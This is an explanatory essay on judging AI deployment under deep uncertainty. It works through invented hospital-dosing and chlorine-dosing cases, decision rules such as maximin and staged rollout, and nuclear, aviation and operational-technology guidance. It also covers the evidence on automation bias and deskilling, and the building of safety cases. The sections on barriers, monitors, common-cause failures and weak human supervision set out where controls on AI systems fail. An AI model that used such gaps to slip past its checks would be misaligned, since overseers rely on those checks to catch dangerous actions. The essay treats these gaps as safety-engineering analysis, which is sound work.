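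But the hospitals could also run a trial for a year first. Assume that the trial harms nobody and always gives the right answer. If the system is sound, the delay costs three lives and the hospitals save the other 27. If it is unsound, they never deploy it. The expected number of lives saved is then:

27(1 − p)

Deploying now is better than waiting a year only if 30 − 50p is greater than 27 − 27p, which requires p to be below 3/23, or about 13%. Between 13% and 60%, deploying now is worse than waiting but still better than never deploying. The trial is worth running because the hospitals can decide against deployment after seeing the results. If they had already signed a contract and would deploy the system whatever the results, the trial would only delay deployment.

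The 13% threshold depends on how long the trial takes and how reliably it detects the fault. A three-year trial would mean giving up the chance to save nine lives, so deploying now would be better for any p up to about 31%. If the trial took one year but missed the fault half the time, the threshold would be about 23%. Real trials are likely to miss some faults, because a short record without failures shows little about rare ones.

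Now suppose the hospitals know only that p is somewhere between 5% and 40%.

| Chance that the system is unsound | Expected lives saved by deploying now | Expected lives saved by a one-year trial first |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27.5 | 25.7 |
| 13% | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| 40% | 10 | 16.2 |

Rejecting the system outright saves nobody, so going ahead in some form is better at every value in the range. But the hospitals can't tell from the calculation whether to start now or run the trial. They could use the midpoint, 22.5%, at which the trial is better, but that would treat the values on either side as equally likely, and nobody has evidence for that. The midpoint would be a guess presented as a probability, which Knight warned against.

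Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) notes that cost-benefit analysis has been at the core of American rule-making since 1981, yet decision science has no consensus method for catastrophes whose probability nobody can quantify. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks AI may pose problems of this kind. Sunstein, who has worked on the subject for many years, describes the end of his article as a "mildly desperate" request for help from decision theorists.

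### The precautionary principle

The best-known proposal is to be cautious until somebody has shown that an activity is safe. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) traces weaker and stronger versions of this idea through several international documents. Under the weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective precautions. By that standard, the hospitals couldn't refuse to buy a cheap dose alarm just because nobody had proved that the AI was faulty. The stronger version in the Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

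Sunstein accepts that it makes sense to spend money to prevent a small chance of disaster. He objects to the strong version of the precautionary principle, which he says "leads in no direction at all". If the hospitals may not take any step that could cause serious harm, they can't deploy the system, which might kill 20 people, or refuse it, which might lead to 30 deaths. They can't even run the trial, because it might lead to three deaths.

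He thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They mind losses more than missed gains, and new dangers alarm them more than familiar ones. A newspaper could name 20 hospital patients whom the AI had killed, but if the hospitals never used it, nobody could name the patients it would have saved.

Sunstein's argument is convincing for the hospitals, where people could die whether or not the AI is used, but weaker where one choice risks far more harm than the other. If the water plant's operators already dose the chlorine safely, a cautious utility loses little by refusing the AI and can follow the principle without contradicting itself.

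In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a restricted version that builds in this difference. He borrowed most of its conditions from John Rawls's theory of justice:

- The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about any gain beyond what the most cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to results that they can't accept.
- The threats are realistic, so nobody can block a project by imagining a far-fetched catastrophe.

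If all four conditions hold, decision-makers should choose the option whose worst result is least bad. The hospitals don't meet the second condition, since they care very much about saving 30 lives. The water plant comes closer, because few customers would accept a risk of poisoning for a slightly lower bill.

The restrictions answer Sunstein's charge, but they leave the principle giving little guidance on most decisions. They also shift the argument to the second condition, since a developer and a patients' group could agree on every fact about the dosing system and still disagree about how much its benefits matter. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) makes the more basic objection that precaution is a collection of different practices, such as those in navigation, which cannot be ranked from weak to strong and have no single principle in common.

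### Preparing for the worst case

Gardiner's final step, choosing the option with the least bad worst result, is a decision rule called maximin, which people can also use without his conditions. Minimax regret is another rule that doesn't require probabilities. People using it work out how far each option could fall short of what would have been best in hindsight, then choose the option whose largest possible shortfall is smallest.

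| Option | If the system is sound | If the system is unsound | Worst result | Greatest shortfall in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 30 lives saved | 20 lives lost | 20 lives lost | 20 lives |
| One-year trial | 27 lives saved | No change | No change | 3 lives |
| Refuse | No change | No change | No change | 30 lives |

The trial and refusal tie under maximin, but the hospitals would prefer the trial because it might save 27 people. The trial is also the better choice under minimax regret.

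These sensible answers depend on the trial being perfect. If it has any chance of missing the fault, its worst result becomes 20 deaths, the same as for deploying now. Under maximin, the hospitals must then refuse the system and give up the 30 lives, even if the chance of a miss is one in a million. Minimax regret has a different flaw: adding an option nobody would choose can change which of the other options ranks best.

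The maximin rule picks the option with the least bad worst case. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls it "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it tends to leave people worse off. He allows four exceptions. In two, the worst case is so bad, or likely enough, that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would also favour eliminating it. The rule makes a difference only in the other two, where nobody can assign probabilities or where extreme outcomes are more likely than moderately bad ones. Even then, he says, the rule is hard to justify if avoiding the worst case means giving up very large gains.

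A less pessimistic approach is to assume the least favourable probability in the range. At 40%, the trial is expected to save 16.2 lives, while deploying now would save 10 and refusing would save none. The hospitals would choose the trial, and a tiny chance of a missed fault wouldn't make them refuse.

In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), the philosopher Lara Buchak distinguishes two reasons for focusing on the worst case. Ambiguity-aversion means assuming that unknown probabilities are unfavourable, while risk-avoidance means giving bad outcomes extra weight even when their probability is known. She argues that risk-avoidance is the better basis for the precautionary principle.

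The difference between aversion to ambiguity and aversion to risk matters once evidence arrives. Suppose further study shows that p is exactly 10%. Deploying now is then expected to save 25 lives and the trial 24.3, so someone averse only to ambiguity would deploy. Someone averse to risk might treat the 10% as if it were 15%, which puts the trial slightly ahead, at about 23 lives to 22.5. Hospital managers who say they are "being cautious" should therefore say whether they are avoiding ambiguity or risk, because more research can resolve only the first concern.

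### Choosing what works under many assumptions

Planners can also look for an option that does acceptably well whichever assumptions turn out to be true, instead of trying to find the best one. They test each option against many combinations of assumptions and note where it does badly.

For any p between 5% and 40%, the one-year trial is expected to save at most about two fewer lives than deploying now, whereas deploying now could save six fewer than the trial. The trial is therefore the more robust choice. If it took three years, its expected shortfall could reach almost eight lives, compared with fewer than three for deploying now, so deploying now would be more robust. The hospitals might do better to find out how long a useful trial takes than to keep arguing about p.

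Testing options across many scenarios still requires someone to choose the assumptions and decide what counts as acceptable. Counting the scenarios in which an option does well in effect treats them as equally likely, which can introduce probabilities that nobody has justified. If every scenario shares a mistake, running more of them won't reveal it.

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) has both the strengths and the weaknesses of this approach. It describes a model that estimates yearly road deaths with and without self-driving cars. Users supply the model's assumptions, including how quickly people adopt the cars, how safe the cars are at first, how fast they improve, and whether people travel more because of them.

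Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios. Introducing the cars early saved more lives in the short term in most of them, and in the long term in all of them, according to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017). It gives these two examples for the United States:

| | Introduce when 10% safer than the average driver | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Year of introduction | 2020 | 2040 |
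| Time until the cars drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting leads to about half a million more deaths in this comparison. The early cars have 20 more years to prevent crashes, and they improve by driving. In the first scenario they are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035, five years before the second scenario begins.

The result depends heavily on two assumptions. One is that the first cars are 10% safer, and assuming this is like telling the hospitals that p is zero. Asked how regulators would know, Kalra said, "No one yet knows how we will demonstrate that level of safety", according to Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*. The study is therefore a strong argument against demanding perfection from cars already known to be safer, but it doesn't help much with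 cars whose safety is in doubt.

The other assumption is that the cars need widespread use to improve quickly. Kalra and Groves found that waiting would do little harm if the cars could improve fast without widespread use, but they thought this implausible. Waymo now reports a low rate of injury crashes after 271 million miles, which gives some reason to doubt their judgement. That distance is less than a hundredth of one per cent of what Americans drive in a year, which is about 3.3 trillion miles, judging by the 2024 death toll and death rate in Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*. However, Waymo's cars did learn on public roads, and they drive in favourable places, so the record doesn't show that developers could have made them as safe without any early deployment.

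RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a robotics company that develops autonomous vehicles, and says he had no influence on the study. Kalra's own conclusion was more moderate than the headline figures. She warned that public anger over one crash could halt the industry, and thought the right time to introduce the cars was probably when they were somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect".

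Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, object to making total deaths the main test. Nobody can measure the effect on deaths in the first years, because the cars have driven too few miles. A bad update could also cause many crashes before anyone withdrew it. If developers release cars before they are safer, in the hope that they will improve, today's road users bear a risk for the benefit of future ones. Kalra and Groves avoid this last problem by starting with cars that are already 10% safer, although some people could still face extra danger despite the better average.

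In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines an extreme case in which American road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but everyone who dies is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding driverless car that has run a red light. He doubts people would accept this, even though it would save 30,000 lives a year. He would instead set a minimum standard for each concern, such as total harm, danger to vulnerable groups and obedience to road rules, and require the cars to meet every standard. Once they did, he would see no reason to wait until they were perfect.

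Koopman concedes that his approach may save fewer lives at first. Each added standard could reduce the number further. But his approach would stop a hospital group from offsetting deaths in one ward against lives saved in another, which an expected-value calculation allows.

In late 2025, Jonathan Slotkin wrote in the *New York Times* that Waymo's results after about 100 million miles were like those of a clinical trial that researchers end early because the treatment works. CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025) argued that far more data was needed. Slotkin's comparison is reasonable for injuries, but there wasn't yet enough data on deaths to justify stopping a trial.

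### Preferring steps that can be undone

When the odds are unknown, a reversible choice has an advantage over an irreversible one because the organisation can still act on what it learns. If no harmless trial exists and the fault shows up only with real patients, the practical alternative for the hospitals is a deployment they can reverse.

Suppose they start in one of their ten hospitals, with a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the possible deaths, and will know after a year whether the system is sound. If it is sound, they save 0.3 lives in the first year and 27 afterwards. If not, they lose two. The expected number of lives saved is:

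27.3(1 − p) − 2p = 27.3 − 29.3p

This is positive for any p below about 93%, while the threshold for deploying everywhere at once is 60%. Starting small is therefore better than refusing for any p from 5% to 40%, so nobody has to agree on an exact figure.

A smaller step also provides less evidence. One hospital has a tenth of the patients, so collecting the same evidence about a rare fault could take ten times as long. The hospitals might expand after a year with no detected faults, even though they had learned very little from it.

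Some steps are also harder to undo than they look. If doctors stop setting doses themselves, they may lose the skill, and switching off the AI won't bring it back. Limiting deaths to two instead of 20 doesn't make those two reversible. Delay can also do permanent harm if a patient dies of a clot in one of the nine hospitals still waiting.

### Unknowns as well as uncertainties

All these methods assume that somebody can at least list what might happen. The preprint *Acceptable Misalignment* (Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) considers robots that keep learning after release, for which even that list is incomplete. It distinguishes uncertainties, which people can study using evidence, from unknowns, such as what a robot will learn or how people will change their habits around it. Imagining scenarios is of limited help because nobody knows how probable they are.

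Developers usually respond by trying to align a robot with human values, so that it will act well even in situations they didn't foresee. Van Lier and colleagues argue that full alignment is impossible. People disagree about values and about who should choose them, values change, and engineers can't encode all their exceptions. Some incidents will therefore happen, and a robot that is very closely aligned could still do something unacceptable. They propose three conditions for accepting the residual risk:

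- It is limited. There are credible bounds on the harm, taking into account how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are, whether the harm is reversible, and whether small harms could add up.
- It is justified. The organisation can defend it publicly, including who bears the risk, who has the power to accept it, and who can get protection or compensation.
- Its assessment is modifiable. People can revise the judgement when conditions change. For example, a playground slide that was safe when it was built may burn children in hotter summers.

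Under the second condition, silence does not count as consent. People may put up with a technology because they lack information or have no alternative, as is the case for most customers of a water utility.

To meet these conditions, van Lier and colleagues propose introducing robots as a social experiment, an idea they take from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel. Developers first test what a robot can do and make sure its appearance doesn't mislead people about its abilities. Experts then decide where it may be used. The robot next works under several layers of supervision in an organisation such as a hospital or museum. Only then does it enter private homes, within limits based on what was learned in the earlier stages. At each stage, the people in charge can stop the experiment or return to an earlier stage.

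Van Lier and colleagues haven't tried the framework on a real robot. They leave open who would oversee its stages and whether it suits systems without a body, such as those based on large language models. The framework also gives no figure for how much harm is too much, so an organisation would still need its own acceptance criterion.

The first condition is the hardest to meet, because it is difficult to put a credible bound on harm that nobody has foreseen. Unlike a list of known faults, a physical cap on the dose can provide such a bound, at least for overdoses, because it works the same way whatever the AI has learned.

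## Restricting what the AI can do

If a physical cap limits the chlorine dose, the utility mainly has to show that the cap works, rather than that the AI system almost never orders a dangerous dose.

The Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) say in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) that no method exists to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail. Confidence in the system may therefore have to come from how engineers arrange the AI and the conventional equipment around it.

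### The barrier calculation

A barrier is a safeguard that stops a dangerous action from causing harm and doesn't depend on the AI behaving well. Suppose the hypothetical water plant fits an electrical circuit, with no software in it, that cuts power to the chlorine pump when the dose gets too high. In this invented example, the circuit fails once in every 1,000 times the plant needs it. The number of fatal overdoses is then:

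fatal overdoses per year = dangerous commands per year × chance that the barrier fails

The plant's limit is one fatal overdose in 500 years, or 0.002 a year. The barrier fails to stop one dangerous command in 1,000, so the plant can tolerate 0.002 ÷ 0.001 = 2 dangerous commands a year. By the rule of three, 1.5 years without a dangerous command would show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that. Without the barrier, the plant would need 1,500 years without a dangerous command to show that it meets its limit.

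The figure for the circuit also needs evidence, which workshop tests can provide. Three thousand successful trips would support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, and a test rig that tripped the circuit once a minute would finish in about two days. The developer's updates don't alter the circuit, so the results remain valid after an update. The plant still has to keep testing because parts wear out. The figure is ordinary for industrial safety equipment. It lies on the boundary between the second and third of the four reliability levels in IEC 61508, the international standard for such equipment.

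Two potentially fatal commands a year would still be a bad record, and the utility would have to look for cheap ways to reduce them under its ALARP duty. But engineers can find out why each time the circuit trips, whereas without a barrier the first dangerous command might kill five people.

### When one event defeats both

Like the event tree, this calculation is invalid if one event can make both the AI and its safeguard fail. The circuit has to measure water flow, because a dose that is safe at full flow can be poisonous when the flow drops. If the circuit and the AI use the same flow meter and it sticks at a high reading, the AI will order too much chlorine and the circuit will let it through. Two separate meters could still both be wrong if the same technician set them incorrectly.

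Suppose that such a common-cause failure defeats the barrier in 1% of the cases in which the AI orders a dangerous dose. With two dangerous commands a year, the risk has two parts:

- Shared failures cause 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 fatal overdoses a year.
- Separate failures of the barrier cause 2 × 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.002 a year.

The total is about 0.022 fatal overdoses a year, or one every 45 years. This rate is eleven times the limit. The table shows what happens if the utility changes one figure at a time.

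| Situation | Fatal overdoses per year | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| No shared failures | 0.002 | At the limit |
| 1% shared failures | 0.022 | 11 times |
| 1% shared failures, barrier ten times as reliable | 0.020 | 10 times |
| 0.1% shared failures | 0.004 | 2 times |
| 1% shared failures, one dangerous command every 5.5 years | 0.002 | At the limit |

Buying a better circuit makes almost no difference, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from events that would defeat any circuit connected the same way.

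The 1% is invented, and a real utility would struggle to replace it with a measured figure. To show by counting that the share is below 0.1%, it would need 3,000 dangerous commands without a shared failure. At two a year, that would take 1,500 years, and the barrier was supposed to avoid such a wait. Workshop tests don't help, because they trip the circuit without reproducing whatever made the AI issue a dangerous command. Butler and Finelli's objection to combining several versions of a program also applies here, because experiments can't show independence at very low failure rates.

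The case for independence must therefore come from the design. The three nuclear regulators recommend diversity, redundancy, separation and segregation, with several independent layers so that safety never depends on just one. At the water plant, the circuit could have its own flow meter from another manufacturer, its own power supply, a different technician and no connection to the network. An engineer can check this on drawings and work rotas, but the check doesn't give a percentage for shared failures, so a cautious utility would also require fewer dangerous commands. If it assumed 1% shared failures and allowed no more than one dangerous command every 5.5 years, it would need about 16.5 plant-years of evidence, which a developer with a few customers could collect.

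An AI system can also weaken a barrier without acting on it directly. The nuclear regulators imagine an AI system that studies maintenance records for a reactor's turbine and recommends skipping some jobs. Less maintenance could make the turbine shut down more often. The reactor's protection system would then have to act more often, and each time it could fail.

### From advice to control

The tightest restriction is to let the AI only give advice, so that it recommends a dose and an operator decides whether to use it. *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for Britain's nuclear regulator, rates advisory systems as low relative risk, systems with limited control as medium, and fully autonomous systems as high. Adelard adds that even an advisory system could be very risky if it misled operators about a critical decision. This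 restriction therefore protects customers only as far as the operator can recognise bad advice.

A looser restriction lets the AI act, but only within bounds. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) describes systems in which every possible output is safe, so nobody has to judge whether each output is correct. The bound could be a maximum value enforced by conventional software or a valve that can't open past a certain point. At the water plant, the AI might choose any dose between 1 and 2 milligrams per litre, if engineers had shown that the whole range was safe at every flow. If the AI also controlled the water's acidity, they would have to show that every combination of the two settings was safe.

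Bounds can make the AI less useful. If dirty river water needs 3 milligrams per litre, the bounds stop the AI from supplying it, and operators have to take over on the days when the plant is hardest to run. Adelard describes this as a general trade-off, in which tighter limits make a system easier to justify but remove some of the reason for using AI. It also points out that a random number generator would be just as safe within the same bounds. The utility therefore has to show both that the AI can't poison anyone and that it doses better than a simple conventional controller.

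If the safe range is too narrow to be useful, the utility can allow a wider one and rely on an independent barrier to stop dangerous actions. Adelard distinguishes monitors that check the AI's inputs, its internal state and its outputs. An input monitor at the plant could switch the AI off when the river is dirtier than anything in its training data. This works well for a single reading but is much harder for camera images, where the monitor may itself need machine learning and so have the same weaknesses as the AI. Adelard also warns against treating a model's own confidence score as a probability. A utility that used this score as its barrier would be relying on the AI to detect its own failures, so the barrier would not be independent.

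Manual fallback, in which people or older equipment take over when the AI fails, is weaker because somebody or something has to notice the failure first. Adelard expects the replacement to usually be a person, since people mostly use AI for jobs that conventional systems can't do. The water plant is better off because it already has another way to set the dose, but it has to keep that method working and keep enough people who can use it. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving fewer opportunities for people to intervene or reverse course.

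A staged rollout is the loosest restriction because it is temporary. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), a report on trial discussions between regulators and nuclear companies, recommends strict controls while people are unsure how reliable an AI component is. Operators can relax some of these controls later if experience shows that they are unnecessarily burdensome. World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector* reports that an earlier exercise of the same kind also recommended phasing in AI.

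The water utility could start by running the AI for 1.5 years without letting it control anything. If the AI never recommended a dangerous dose, the utility would have the evidence it needs to support the figure of two dangerous commands a year, at no risk to its customers. That evidence would be weaker than it looks, because the operators' own doses would have kept the plant in familiar conditions. Once the AI sets the dose, a series of small errors could take the plant into conditions that neither the operators nor the AI have encountered. The utility might therefore let the AI make small adjustments to the dose during the day, when more staff are present, before letting it do so at night. As with the acceptance criterion, the utility should decide in advance how many plant-years each stage requires.

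### Guidance for operational technology

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the most direct official advice for a utility in this position. Operational technology means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and valves. Nine agencies from seven countries wrote the guidance, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD).

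The agencies say that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, partly because the models can produce plausible falsehoods. They don't object to all AI near the machinery, noting that some modern controllers already run small, pre-trained models for tasks such as balancing loads and maintaining a known safe state. A small dosing model is closer to these models than to a chatbot that tells the night operator whether to ignore an alarm.

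The agencies write that "humans are responsible for functional safety", meaning the physical safety of the process. They advise organisations to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision. They also admit that when AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before operators know about it. Requiring a person to approve each action can prevent this in cases where having someone watch a screen may not.

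Their advice on fallback is more specific:

- Every process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control.
- The organisation should decide which results would trigger the switch, such as performance below a set threshold.
- Its emergency procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the AI.
- Its contract with the supplier should say when it can turn AI features off, and leave that control with the operator.

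The agencies also prefer designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI system permanent access to that network. This helps keep a barrier independent of the AI, because an attacker who takes over the AI has no ready route to the equipment that protects against it. Testing should begin on purpose-built equipment and move to realistic systems that aren't in service before it reaches the plant.

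These recommendations are voluntary and include no numbers, so a utility could follow all of them without knowing how often its fallback would fail. The agencies also recommend first asking whether an established technology would meet the need. For many plants, that may be the most useful question in the document, because a conventional controller that doses almost as well as the AI avoids most of these problems.

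### How aviation and nuclear regulators confine AI

Aviation regulators are starting with AI that helps people rather than replacing them. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, defines three levels of AI: Level 1 assists a person, Level 2 works with a person, and Level 3 is advanced automation, in which the person may be somewhere else or not present. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the agency's first proposal for AI rules prepares the industry for Levels 1 and 2 only. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA has also drafted guidance that explores Level 3, so it doesn't seem to consider the restriction permanent.

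Some pilots want stricter rules. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their inputs and decisions, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Pilots have an interest in protecting their jobs, but also in their own safety, since they would be on board if such a system failed.

Regulators are especially wary of AI that keeps learning in service. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Adelard says the operator of a nuclear site would have to show that every future change in the AI's behaviour is safe, which Adelard thinks is infeasible in most cases. It would allow continuous learning only where people could tolerate anything the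 AI might learn to do. The water utility could reasonably adopt the same rule by freezing the dosing model between updates.

In a joint paper, the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators sort uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how independently the AI acts. In the hardest category, a failure would be serious and nobody can check the AI's decisions in time, so either the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to make up for its failure. In some cases the consequences may be too severe to justify using AI at all. But the regulators also say failure may be tolerable for a robot that handles radioactive material in a sealed box, because it might have a negligible chance of damaging the box and would spare workers a dose of radiation. The paper doesn't set formal requirements, and each country will make its own decisions.

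Very little of this has reached working plants. In 2024 ONR wrote that nobody had yet used AI to perform a critical safety or security function in Britain's civil nuclear sector. Its 2026 report still found only limited examples of AI in operation, particularly in support of safety. The companies in that exercise considered only models that perform a single task and don't learn after training.

One proposed system would examine X-ray images of welds. A radiographer would review the serious defects it finds and only a sample of the welds it clears. The target is a 90% chance of detecting a serious defect, with 95% confidence, which is the current industry standard. A system that found 29 out of 29 known defects would pass, because one with only a 90% detection rate has less than a 5% chance of finding all 29. Even a system that passes could miss one defect in ten, so other protections have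 to prevent a missed defect from causing a leak.

Another system would pick out particular items of nuclear waste. It currently detects about 80% of them, while the existing manual process has sent nothing to the wrong place. A gamma-ray detector that doesn't use AI would check the radioactivity of the items the AI identifies. A detector and a camera are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason, so this is a good barrier in that respect, but an item the AI overlooks might never reach the detector. ONR found no fundamental reason why either proposal would conflict with existing regulation, though it says this isn't a formal regulatory position.

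### Whether people can supervise AI

Many of these restrictions rely on a person to catch the AI's mistakes. The three nuclear regulators warn that people may stop checking a system that usually works well and so stop being an effective backup. Adelard adds that some failures look so plausible that nobody can assume an operator will step in.

Experiments with doctors support both warnings. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated only 20% correctly and the most experienced 45%.

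Explanations may not help people spot bad advice from an AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 clinicians, who diagnosed patients from written cases and chest X-rays. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its answer, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the starting level, and the improvement over the biased model alone was small enough to be due to chance.

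*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to bring gains when the people were better than the AI, and losses when the AI was better. Oversight can still be useful against rare accidents, because a supervisor who slightly lowers average performance by overruling good decisions might also stop a decision that would have killed somebody.

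But rare errors are also the hardest to catch. Suppose the dosing system sets a new dose every 15 minutes, or about 35,000 times a year, and two of those doses are dangerous. If an operator wrongly questioned 1% of the sensible doses, she would raise about 350 false alarms a year, and her managers would probably ask her to stop. Errors were far more common in the experiments, so the results may be too optimistic for a control room.

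Supervisors can also lose the skill they need to take over. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They looked only at colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI. The figures below come from *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning.

| | Three months before AI arrived | Three months after |
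|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Colonoscopies that found an adenoma | 226 | 145 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |

The rate at which the doctors found adenomas fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients in the later period. All 19 doctors were experienced and had already learned to work alone.

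The study wasn't randomized, so it doesn't prove that AI caused the decline. The patients whom doctors examined without AI may have been different before and after AI became available, and a seasonal change or other trend could also have contributed. The review found no other direct evidence on the question. A newer prospective trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, examines it with a different measure, the share of colonoscopies that find a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

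There is also weak evidence in the other direction. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported better results in later colonoscopies among doctors who had trained with AI, but the study included only six doctors. AI may help beginners learn what to look for while making experienced doctors less attentive, but nobody has shown this.

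The Polish result is enough reason for the water utility to have operators set the dose by hand regularly, since practice takes little effort and the fallback depends on it. ONR also expects safety cases to cover how reliance on AI could affect staff skills in the short and long term.

### When oversight helps and when it only assigns blame

Oversight is most likely to help when the supervisor has information that the AI doesn't. An operator who sees only the AI's probe reading will think the dose is normal when the probe is wrong, which is another common-cause failure. If she also tests a sample from the storage tank by hand, she can catch the error without understanding the AI. She still needs the time and authority to stop the water before it leaves the tank, and few enough false alarms that she takes each alarm seriously.

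Without those conditions, a supervisor may do little except take the blame when something goes wrong. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. The employee behind the wheel had been watching a video on her phone. American accident investigators blamed her inattention, but they also criticised Uber for doing too little about the known risk that people stop paying attention when they supervise automation. Prosecutors didn't charge the company, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this kind of role a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 paper of that name, because the person in it absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over.

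A utility can find out which kind of supervisor it has by running drills. With the chlorine pump safely disconnected, it could show operators a dangerous recommendation at an unexpected moment and record whether they stop it. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of fake weapons to X-ray scans. Thirty varied drills without a miss would support the assumption, used earlier in the plant's event tree, that operators fail to notice one overdose in ten. If the operators miss several, or the utility never runs the drills, it shouldn't count their supervision as a safeguard in its risk estimate.

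## The written justification and when it lapses

The hypothetical water utility now has a limit of one fatal overdose in 500 years, an estimate of the risk, and a cut-off circuit that doesn't depend on the AI. It still has to show other people why these add up to an acceptable risk, usually by writing a safety case. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries have since adopted them, including carmaking, healthcare and the management of high-rise buildings.

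### How a safety case is built

A safety case starts with a top claim, which has to be definite enough to be true or false. The utility could claim that version 3 of the dosing system, at this plant and with the cut-off circuit fitted, will cause a fatal overdose less than once in 500 years on average. "The dosing system is safe" would be too vague. The utility then breaks the top claim into sub-claims and supports each one with evidence. The figures here are invented and mostly come from the earlier barrier calculation.

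| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The AI orders a dangerous dose at most once in 5.5 years | 16.5 plant-years at other plants without a dangerous order |
| The circuit's own faults stop it working at most 1 time in 1,000 | 3,000 successful trips in a workshop |
| At most 1% of dangerous orders come from an event that also defeats the circuit | Drawings and work rotas that show separate meters, power supplies and technicians |
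| The AI has no other way to cause a fatal overdose | A hazard analysis of the whole plant |

The argument explains how the sub-claims lead to the top claim. Here it is a calculation:

1/5.5 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.002 fatal overdoses a year

The utility also states that it assumes the developer hasn't changed the model, the river stays within the range of conditions at the other plants, and staff test the circuit every month. The case covers only chlorine overdoses, so the utility needs a separate argument about underdoses.

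Next, the utility looks for defeaters. One engineer notices that the 16.5 plant-years come from plants on calm rivers, but this river floods. The utility therefore has operators set the dose during floods and adds that restriction to the top claim. Another engineer finds that one technician will adjust both flow meters in August while a colleague is on holiday, so the utility changes the rota.

A harder problem is that nobody has measured the 1%. If the true figure is 2%, the plant will have a fatal overdose about once in 260 years, nearly twice as often as the limit allows. This doubt could reverse the conclusion, so the risk owner shouldn't simply sign for it. The utility can instead require that the AI order a dangerous dose at most once in 11 years. The plant then stays within its limit even at 2%, but the utility needs 33 plant-years of evidence instead of 16.5.

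The figure could still be 5%, and the plant would then have a fatal overdose about once every 215 years. The utility records this result and why its engineers think 5% is unlikely. The operations director, as the named risk owner, then decides whether to accept the chance that they are wrong. If she signs, she accepts a specific risk with a known consequence, which is much better than signing a statement that "residual risks are acceptable".

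*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a way to summarise progress as a score, x|y, where y is the number of defeaters in the argument and x is the number its writers have resolved. The score is simple, but it gives the holiday rota the same weight as the unmeasured 1%. A team that looks for only one defeater and resolves it can also get a perfect 1|1.

### What Assurance 2.0 adds

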